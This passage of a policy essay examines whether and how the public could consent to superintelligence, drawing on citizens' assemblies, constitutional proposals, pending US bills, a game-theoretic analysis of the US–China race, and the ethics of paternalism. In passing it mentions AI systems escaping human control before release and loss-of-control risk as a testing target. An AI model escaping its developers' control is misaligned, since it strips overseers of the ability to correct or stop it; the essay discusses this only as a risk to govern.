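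| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | Adopted one principle |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to gather public input | Set up a team to continue the work |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 residents | Fraudulent AI-generated advertisements | Passed a law |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 residents | AI in the European Union | Received recommendations |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people | How its models should answer | Revised some of its rules |

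Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment tested how public input affects a model. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's suggestions through Polis, an online tool that identifies statements that people with different opinions support. They did not meet or hear from experts. Researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", trained one model on it, and compared that model with another trained on Anthropic's own principles.

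*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that the public's constitution and the company's overlapped by roughly 50%. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it was less biased across nine social dimensions than the model trained on the company's version, and performed equally well on language and reasoning. This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules, and that their rules differ from a company's.

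In 2024 Anthropic took a principle about respecting disability rights from the experiment and added it to those it used for its Claude 3 models. But the 79-page constitution it published in January 2026 does not refer to the experiment, and Abiri accuses the company of ignoring its own evidence. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the document with input from the model and some outside experts. Anthropic had no duty to use the participants' 2023 input, so they could not object when it stopped asking for it.

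Landemore is similarly disappointed with OpenAI's grants, which she thinks led to far less than the company could support. Meta's forums involved much more deliberation. In 2022 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team helped run small online discussion groups for Meta. The later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, considered questions such as whether chatbots should disclose that they are chatbots and how long companies should keep data.

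The largest recent exercise involved almost no deliberation. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. An interview can uncover more than a poll, but this sample left out everyone who avoids Claude, including those who do so because they object to what Anthropic is building.

Taiwan has the clearest case of an AI assembly that led to a law. TIME's *Audrey Tang* describes how Tang, the island's first digital minister, introduced "alignment assemblies" in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, the policy group that later worked with Anthropic. One early exercise, on generative AI, included workshops in Taipei and Tainan, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The best-known assembly followed in 2024, when scammers were using faked celebrity videos in advertisements.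 Tang recalls that the government texted 200,000 random numbers and chose a group of 447 people whose makeup matched the population's.

The participants met online at 44 tables of about ten. AI software displayed transcripts, prompted quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. A table could put forward an idea only if everyone there could live with it, a rule that Tang calls "consent, if not consensus". A language model then combined these ideas into a package, which included making platforms liable for losses from deepfake advertisements they had not checked. The package won the support of 85% of the assembly, and the rest said they could live with it. Several parties backed the resulting law, and Tang reports that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

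The fall probably owes more to the new penalties than to the assembly, and legislators might have adopted similar measures without it. But the assembly considered a specific problem while parliament was still free to act, which most consultations on AI have not done. Belgium's panel, for example, met over three weekends in early 2024, during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union. Its members saw promise in AI but wanted people to stay in control of it. The panel came too late to influence the main terms of the EU's AI Act, which European negotiators had settled in December 2023.

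California opened a consultation on AI in May 2026. According to a conversation on archive.tw (2026), any resident can describe how automation affects their work, and the answers may inform the state's legal and economic responses to frontier AI companies. An open invitation reaches more people than selection by lottery. But Britain's GM debate attracted mostly people who already cared about GM, and California's consultation could easily attract a similarly self-selected group.

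### A constitution written by the public

Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* proposes that citizens help draft a constitution for AI through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. Every frontier model operating in the country, whether built by a company or a government, would have to be trained on it. Court-like public bodies would interpret its principles in particular cases, and regulators would check that developers complied.

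Abiri wants to correct two defects in the legitimacy of AI systems. The first is opacity, since people cannot follow how a model reaches its decisions. A published constitution helps them debate the general rules, though it does not explain any single answer. The second is what he calls the "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has settled the principles the systems apply. A company cannot correct this just by publishing excellent principles, because that does not give anyone else a part in choosing them.

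The proposal would have prevented Anthropic from dropping the public's rules when it rewrote its constitution. It would do less to secure public consent to superintelligence. Abiri assumes that training a model on written principles works as its developers claim, but people who fear losing control of superintelligence doubt that it does. His constitution would also govern how models behave only after someone has decided to build them. A country could add a clause forbidding superintelligence until voters had approved it, but regulators would have to enforce that clause against companies, because training a model cannot stop a company from building it.

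### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

Landemore has argued for years that randomly chosen citizens should help to govern AI. According to Democracy Without Borders, she and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested replacing or supplementing OpenAI's appointed board with an assembly drawn from around the world. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) focuses instead on public institutions, and calls for deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global citizens' assembly.

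The newest proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, concerns how fast AI should advance. Landemore and Tang published it on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress. They think companies and governments would hold back if they trusted their rivals to do the same. That trust requires verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verification, but a rival government has little reason to believe evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply limits the companies set. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier companies and national governments.

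If a global citizens' assembly had 1,000 members chosen by lottery in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China, 40 from the United States and two or three from Malawi. A farmer in Malawi would have the same chance of a seat as a shareholder in Anthropic, unlike in any parliament or on any company board.

Independence would be harder to achieve than representation. Members from China and other authoritarian states would have to go home to governments that punish dissent. Secret ballots would help, though members might still hesitate to speak. Funding could also be a problem. If AI companies or one government paid for travel, interpreters and staff, the other side could reject the assembly for the same reason it distrusts the companies' evaluators.

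Landemore and Tang want the public to set the pace, but they reject coercion and do not think a single world power has to control frontier AI. Companies and countries would have to follow the assembly's judgement out of trust. Each would keep to a limit because an assembly that favoured none of its rivals had backed the limit, and because evaluators could show that the others were keeping to it too. Governments would still have to write the limit into law to punish anyone who broke it.

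A citizens' assembly could reassure Washington and Beijing that both were keeping to an agreed pace of AI development without ever considering whether superintelligence should arrive at all. Being a credible witness to that agreement would not necessarily give the assembly the authority to consent to superintelligence. To support the consent argument, it would need to be able to answer "never" or "not yet", and governments would have to promise in advance to respect that answer.

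Landemore's August plan is more explicit about enforcement. It proposes a global constitution for AI that no court could enforce but that would gain influence over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Those who refused to join could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of computer chips. That threat would be serious for most countries but much weaker for the United States, whose companies design the leading chips.

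She would build this constitution in three stages:

- AI chatbots would ask a large part of humanity what it wants from AI and what AI should never do, and produce a draft within months.
- People would discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed a concluding global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

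The plan would be fast because the companies already reach so many people, with more than a billion using ChatGPT alone each month. But these companies, whose authority is in dispute, would also collect and summarise the evidence. Landemore acknowledges that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. Some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society on earth. The September proposal avoids much of this difficulty by requiring independence from the companies.

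One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further than either plan. It proposes combining a Global AI Assembly with public ownership stakes in powerful AI companies, and letting the public decide AI's rules and goals. Owners can refuse to fund a project, so ownership would give the public some power over whether to build superintelligence, but only where governments could acquire a large enough stake.

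### A citizens' track at the United Nations

A global assembly would need an official body to receive its conclusions, and Landemore suggests the UN. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, is already trying to bring citizens into the UN's discussions. It wants community assemblies and global deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, provides the interim secretariat. The Citizens' Track's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly.

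The campaign is directed at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. It launched a white paper around the time of that session. At the end of July it sent recommendations for the next session, and in September it began designing a toolkit for local assemblies. The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the session's chairs to look for common understandings on priority areas.

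Member states lead the Dialogue, and it cannot order any of them to stop building superintelligence, but it is one of the few places where Malawi and the United States discuss AI on formally equal terms. The Center on International Cooperation points out that including everyone gives the process legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder. An assembly of individuals could avoid some of this difficulty, because its members could decide by majority vote instead of seeking wording that every government accepts. But governments would be free to ignore the result, as they were in 2021.

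### Who chooses the question

Critics can fairly say that a sponsor controls an assembly by controlling its question. Meta asked about bullying in its virtual world, but not about whether it should pursue superintelligence. The companies would probably reply that they wanted advice on their own products, which is reasonable as long as nobody presents the answers as permission for anything else.

Members of climate assemblies do not always stay within the limits a sponsor expects, but in France the sponsor kept control of what happened to their proposals. In 2019 the French government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level. They made 149 proposals, including a referendum on making severe environmental damage a crime. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately and parliament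 weakened many others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, credit more than 200 climate assemblies with raising ambition. The French case suggests that it is easier for an assembly to recommend ambitious measures than to get them into law. Ireland did somewhat better. In 2017, 80% of its assembly's members were willing to pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. A parliamentary committee took up the assembly's work, and the government later committed to steady increases in the carbon tax.

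A citizens' assembly could consider whether to build superintelligence. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026) recommends using assemblies to decide what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It would leave specialists to diagnose technical incidents, since they can work quickly and handle dangerous information. Whether to accept the risk of superintelligence is a decision about values, although members would need specialists to explain how large the risk might be.

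However, the voting rule could decide the outcome before discussion begins. Under Taiwan's rule, the most drastic proposals would rarely get past a single table. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 30% of Americans thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. A random table of ten would have a 97% chance of including at least one person with this view, so a proposal to allow development would rarely win everyone's agreement unless discussion changed minds. A permanent ban would also fail at most tables, because many other people want the benefits. If both proposals failed, the default would continue, which at present means that companies keep developing AI. An assembly on superintelligence would do better to have all its members vote on the main options and to publish the vote count for each.

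### Whether a few hundred people can answer for billions

Like the Danish panellists, an assembly's members can consent only for themselves. Their verdict is evidence of what other people would think after similar study, so for everyone else it is hypothetical consent. This is much better evidence than a philosopher's guess, because it comes from real people. But Dworkin's objection still applies, since people outside the assembly have not agreed to anything.

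Defenders reply that parliaments also let a few hundred people decide for millions. But voters choose members of parliament and can remove them, while nobody outside an assembly chose its members. In remarks on the website of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang maintains that samples of 1,000 and 10,000 people tend to reach the same conclusions, but concedes that most people are never invited and need other ways to take part.

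Ireland has shown how to connect a citizens' assembly with the wider electorate. Its assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered the constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of the members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In a referendum in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly gave politicians confidence to hold the referendum and helped to shape the law that followed, while voters authorised the change. A country could also use an assembly followed by a referendum to make decisions about superintelligence.

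No equivalent exists for the whole world, but the Global Assembly of 2021 tested the first half of the sequence. Its organisers picked 100 places, weighted by population, asked local groups to recruit people near each one, and drew the members by lottery. The 100 members spent 68 hours over eleven weeks discussing climate change online, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the UN summit in Glasgow. The project showed that people with very different languages, incomes and schooling can deliberate together, but it had no visible effect on the agreement that governments reached. Each member also stood in for nearly 80 million people, most of whom never heard of the assembly, so it would be hard to claim that it spoke for humanity.

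### How briefings can steer the result

Assembly members rely on what the organisers tell them. This matters more for superintelligence than for local planning because few people can check the information against their own experience. A briefing that began with cures for cancer might produce a different verdict from one that began with extinction. Many of the best-informed experts work for AI companies or for groups that campaign against them.

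The usual safeguard against biased briefing materials is to have people with opposing views approve them and to let members call their own witnesses. Organisers could also run two assemblies with briefings from different teams. If 55% of one assembly and 35% of the other accepted superintelligence, the different briefings might explain much of the gap, and neither result would be a safe basis for a decision. If both results were near 35%, critics would find it much harder to blame the materials.

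AI facilitators can also introduce bias, since a model that summarises a discussion can leave out an awkward argument without anyone noticing. Taiwan used a publicly developed model for this work. Landemore suggests having several models debate a draft so that their disagreements are recorded, but admits that a few companies would still control the models. If an assembly were considering superintelligence, the facilitator's developer would have an interest in the verdict, so people with no such interest should write the final summary, and the assembly's members should approve it line by line.

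## How long consent would take, and whether rivals would wait

Asking the public about superintelligence would take at least months, and AI companies would keep working in the meantime unless somebody stopped them. People can refuse something only while it can still be avoided, so an irreversible step has to wait for their answer. A reversible step can go ahead sooner, as long as people can later withdraw their agreement and get back roughly what they had before.

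### Which steps would have to wait

Companies can undo many steps in AI development. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationalities, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. The public could therefore withdraw its consent to a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not to one that a company had published for anyone to download, because the copies would stay on other people's machines.

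Automated AI research is harder to classify. A company could switch off its AI researchers, but it would keep their discoveries, and fast progress might lead to superintelligence before anyone had reviewed the work. Some steps are also reversible in principle but not in practice. If hospitals and power grids came to depend on a system, people who wanted to switch it off might find the disruption too great. Renewable consent protects them only if somebody maintains a way to manage without the system.

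Supporters of delay disagree about how much should wait. Aguirre wants development to halt before AI combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at the level of the most capable humans, with hard caps on computation to enforce the halt. Only humanity's agreement would end it, so it has no deadline and might never end.

Others ask for development to continue more slowly, so that people have time to make up their minds. DemNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may be a way to "slow things down just enough" for decisions to become legitimate. But extra time does not produce consent by itself. If companies took two more years and nobody asked the public anything, they would have no more permission to build superintelligence than before.

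A third group would have the government approve AI development stage by stage. Useful work could continue, and the government could still refuse before the irreversible step. How well this works depends on who gives the approval and what they have to consider.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has worked more on staged approval than on any other kind of delay. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making the largest developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Three newer proposals would instead create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger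 state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |

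The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Testing before internal use also matters, because a system could escape human control before its developer sells it.

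The sponsors defend these measures as protection against danger. Jacobs promises that Americans' safety would never depend "on a company's promise" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause had asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Such rules would make companies more accountable, but a regulator that looked only at safety would have to approve a superintelligence that passed its tests, even if most people did not want one.

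Congress could fill this gap with one more clause. The regulator could approve models up to a stated level of capability, and a developer that wanted to go further would need a new vote of both houses. Americans would then know which of their representatives had permitted superintelligence, though people elsewhere would still have no vote.

### A timeline for asking

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He expected one or two more years of the same trend to bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act early in 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in the second half of 2028, after those two years had passed.

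Other public decisions give an idea of how long consent might take. To compare their length with the pace of AI, suppose that superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within three years if nobody restrains it, and that the risk of its arrival stays constant. The chance that it arrives during a process lasting *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/3).

| Process | Duration | Chance that superintelligence arrives first |
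|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly on climate change, 2021 | 11 weeks | 5% |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from signature to entry into force, 1968–70 | 20 months | 32% |
| Irish abortion reform, from the assembly's first meeting to the new law, 2016–18 | 26 months | 39% |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force, 2021–24 | 39 months | 53% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from signature to entry into force, 1993–97 | 51 months | 63% |
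| Canada's search for a nuclear waste site | Nearly 15 years | 97% |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, open for signature since 1996 | 30 years, and not yet in force | 99.9% |

The even chance within three years is only an assumption, but any forecast close to it implies about the same difficulty. The treaty figures also understate how long agreement takes, because they leave out the negotiations. The UN General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, more than eight years before one took effect.

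Diplomacy can occasionally go much faster. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the treaty took effect less than three months after the final talks began. After nearly five years of unsuccessful talks, the governments succeeded by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on how to inspect for them.

### What would take two years and what would take decades

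Consent could take one or two years if a single country used institutions it already had. An assembly could meet for six months, and the legislature or the voters could decide within the following year. In his pacing essay, Amodei hoped to gain about the same amount of time, though mainly for safety research. Landemore would prefer several years of in-person deliberation, but proposes starting with a faster online consultation because "we may not have that much time".

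If every country had to agree, consent could take decades. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. A halt until researchers solve alignment, as in the model treaty on superintelligence, could last just as long. Sanders and Casar would make their ban permanent.

The required level of support may matter more than the procedure. Holding a referendum takes a day, but if approval requires two-thirds of the vote and the public is evenly split, it could take a generation for enough people to change their minds.

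### The objection that legislatures are too slow

Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI could go from a toy to the country of geniuses. If companies keep building during the debate, the vote may come too late to matter, but making them stop until Congress decides would impose a ban that nobody voted for.

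An early law might also aim at the wrong danger. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the rules omit some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its own rules much more quickly and easily than Congress can revise a law.

Congress's recent record gives the objection some support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders that same week for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) thought it fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at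 the wheel".

But legislators can move quickly when they want to. Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte published a broad draft on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They introduced its core as the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls those seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject. Congress passed a law putting atomic energy under civilian control just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

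The executive branch can act faster still. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, and the administration had cleared a broad release by 8 July. Officials could use a power like this to hold back a system while slower institutions decided. This power currently has a weak legal basis. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), from a group of senators, points out that the executive order on pre-release review provides only for a voluntary process, and asks for a public and durable one in law. Without a public process, officials could both delay and release models in private.

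The best reply to Amodei is to separate the decision to hold back from the decision to go ahead. A short law could forbid superintelligence until Congress had voted on it, without trying to foresee every technical danger. For emergencies, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly help set the limits of action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them.

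The drawback of this reply is that if a prohibition lasts until Congress votes, opponents of superintelligence could keep it in place by blocking the vote. A fixed date for the vote, perhaps two years after the law passed, would make that harder.

In June, Amodei's answer was to make policy faster. He proposed rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He thought that AI might later need much stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials, but that legislators should not impose them too early. Yet he also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is a reason not to wait for clear evidence when the harm would be irreversible. Slowing AI down would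 also narrow the gap between AI and politics, and by September Amodei was asking for that too.

### The objection that voters know too little

Hardly anyone has enough information to give informed consent. Even frontier AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. Schiff has spent four years learning about AI and still describes himself as "far from an expert", and he is not sure that all his colleagues have made the same effort. If people decided without understanding the issue, their permission to the companies would mean little, and a refusal could lead to deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

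Some of the missing knowledge may not exist until somebody builds the system. If nobody can understand superintelligence until developers build it, a requirement that people understand it before permitting it can never be met.

Part of this objection is mistaken, because voters have to decide how much danger to accept, which doesn't require them to predict how a model will behave. Jurors can listen to pathologists and reach a verdict without being pathologists themselves. The comparison makes expert advice on AI look more settled than it is, though, since AI researchers usually agree with one another less than pathologists do.

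Staged approval would let voters use what was learned from building one generation of models to decide whether to permit the next. The method fails at the last stage, because nobody can study a finished superintelligence before somebody has made one. Voters would then be deciding whether to accept a gamble with unknown odds. Developers would not know the odds either, so the voters' ignorance is no reason to leave the choice to developers. But it does mean that defenders of consent should stop promising informed consent in the full medical sense, because the most they can offer voters is an honest description of the gamble.

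### The objection that a country that waits loses

The American Enterprise Institute warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The institute's example was Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Amodei thinks a country even three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If a dictatorship won the race, countries that had waited for public consent might lose the elections and parliaments through which their citizens give it.

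Game theory can make this objection precise. Suppose that countries A and B each choose whether to wait for the public's answer or to race. If both wait, each gains 3 points. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each gains 1. Suppose also that any race, by one country or both, might cause a catastrophe in which each country loses 20 points. If the risk is 5%, each country's expected loss is 1 point. In the table, A's result comes first.

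| 5% risk | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other waits, and 0 instead of −1 if the other races. So both race and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

If the risk is 15%, the figure Roussel and colleagues use in their model, the expected loss rises to 3 points, and nothing else changes.

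| 15% risk | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

A still does better by racing if B races, but it does better by waiting if B waits. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. A hunter settles for the hare only after losing faith in the others. Landemore and Tang argue that the AI race is like this.

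*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar view and calls the situation a trust dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contrasts the AI race with the nuclear arms race, in which a country that builds weapons first can take something from its rival. A superintelligence that no one could control would harm the winner as well.

The greater the danger, the less trust a country needs in order to wait. In the second table, A should wait if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to wait too. With a risk of 11%, A would need to be 83% confident, and with a risk of 20%, only 33%. If the risk is below 10%, no amount of trust is enough, because the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. So two advisers who argue about whether China can be trusted may actually disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is.

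More detailed models give broadly similar results. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, and that cooperation is more stable when it does not. But their model assumes that exactly one country will develop the technology, so it can compare careful and reckless development but cannot represent a public that refuses both.

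Roussel and colleagues do include a pause in their model, and find that countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. In one case, the leading country prefers to pause but the one behind sees a chance to overtake it. The leader could then wait safely only while its lead lasted, or with inspectors in the other country. They concede that the room for a moratorium seems limited at present, but expect it to grow as governments take the danger more seriously.

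### What would tell the two games apart

We cannot tell which game countries are in just from seeing them race. Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the standard theory of investment predicts delay under extreme uncertainty, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that the result could be catastrophic. They would do this in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does, but also in a stag hunt if neither trusted the other to hold back.

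If the race is a stag hunt, a government that knows its rival has stopped would stop too, so reliable inspections might be all that an agreement needs. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, the government would keep going in order to win, and an agreement would also need penalties large enough to change its mind. *The Manhattan Trap* expresses doubt that any realistic commitment could do this when states believe their survival is at stake.

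Evidence on inspections is mixed. Aguirre thinks they are feasible because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could track the chips through the supply chain. But in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. He testified that he had been unaware of it, according to Hashim and colleagues. Inspectors would need much better records of where chips go. The two governments could test inspections by each hiding a few training runs in its own data centres for the other's inspectors to find. If the inspectors missed most of the runs, neither government could place much confidence in the other's promise to wait.

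American intentions are easy to test in principle. Landemore and Tang report that "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding regulation. Anyone who makes this argument sincerely should accept a slowdown that China verifiably joins. An official who still refused would show that he wanted to win, which points to a prisoner's dilemma.

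Less is known about China's intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and warns that the United States could provoke the race it fears. Alibaba's plans suggest that at least one Chinese company also wants to build superintelligence, and a government might keep a military project secret. How Beijing divides its scarce chips between everyday products and the largest training runs, and how it replies to a serious offer of mutual inspection, would both be better evidence than speeches.

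### Whether a rival's conduct is an excuse

If the evidence is bad and China races regardless, the United States has a reason to race as well, since in the second table it scores −2 by racing and −3 by not racing. But that extra point goes to the United States, while a farmer in Malawi, who has agreed to neither project, faces a 15% risk whichever country wins.

The excuse looks weaker if a second racer adds to the farmer's danger, and countries may well take more risks when they race each other. If the chance of catastrophe were 15% with one racer and 25% with two, an American decision to join would add ten percentage points to her risk. Joining would also be a mistake for the United States, whose payoff would be −4 if it joined and −3 if it stayed out.

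Under ordinary morality, people may defend themselves, but there are limits on what they may do to bystanders. Someone under fire may shoot back, but may not blow up a crowded building to stop the gunman if there is another way. By the same standard, a government that cited a rival to justify racing to build superintelligence would have to show that the rival's project was real, that joining the race would make the rest of the world safer, and that offers of inspection and controls on chips had failed. If both governments were racing, each could truthfully blame the other, but the people they endangered would not have consented to either project.

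A rival's conduct is also no reason for a government to avoid asking its own citizens for consent. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, President Roosevelt still asked Congress to declare war, and Congress voted the day after the attack.

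## Whether a consent requirement is paternalistic

A government that asks its citizens before allowing superintelligence makes everyone who already wants it wait. Critics can call that paternalistic, a word that covers several complaints. One is that a consent requirement stops willing people from using or building what they want. Another is that campaigners speak for a public that never authorised them to. The most serious is that delay harms people who never agreed to wait, above all the sick and the poor.

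### What makes an act paternalistic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses a definition by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about hypothetical contracts). Someone acts paternalistically towards another person if she interferes with his liberty or autonomy without his consent, and only because she believes it will be good for him. Motorcycle helmet laws are a standard example.

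John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalistic laws in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society could rightfully use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" (quoted in Pomona College's *Paternalism*, 2012).

Mill allowed an exception for ignorance. If a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in time, a bystander may hold him back. Joel Feinberg called this soft paternalism. It lets others intervene to find out whether the man is choosing knowingly and voluntarily. If he is, and he still wants to cross, they must let him, whereas a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him.

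Mill also thought people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all their later freedom. In an earlier essay, *Paternalism*, Dworkin concludes that even an argument based on the absolute value of free choice permits some paternalism.

### People who want superintelligence now

Suppose an engineer would accept a 10% chance of death for a much longer life. If superintelligence endangered only him, Mill would object to a law that made him wait for his neighbours' permission. But it would endanger his neighbours too, so the law's purpose can be to protect them.

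According to the encyclopedia, a ban on making cigarettes is paternalistic, even though it restricts the manufacturer and not the smoker, because it protects people who chose the risk. Banning a manufacturer from polluting the air isn't paternalistic, because the people it protects didn't choose the risk. Superintelligence is closer to pollution, since no company could confine the danger to its customers.

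Mill's principle covers risk as well as harm, since he thought an act was no longer a matter of personal liberty once it carried "a definite risk of damage" to others. A critic could answer that the risk from superintelligence isn't definite. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that the bill by Sanders and Casar would ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. A society can't wait for the harm when the harm might be extinction, but Schlangen has a better point about the bill's details. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics. One of them is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate research. Read literally, the bill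 could take away models that people already use, whatever its sponsors intend.

The reply that other people bear the risk answers the charge of paternalism when someone wants to launch a system that might escape human control, but not when the risk stays with the user. An adult who relies on a chatbot for company may be making a mistake, but he isn't endangering anyone else. The reply also fails for a campaigner whose real worry is that people will lose their sense of purpose once machines do their jobs, because many of those people might be glad to stop working.

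Unemployment is harder to classify. It hurts other people, but Mill denied that every harm to others justifies a restriction. Someone who wins a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, yet Mill thought society should interfere only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. On that view, lost jobs alone would not justify stopping superintelligence, though a permanent loss of self-government would.

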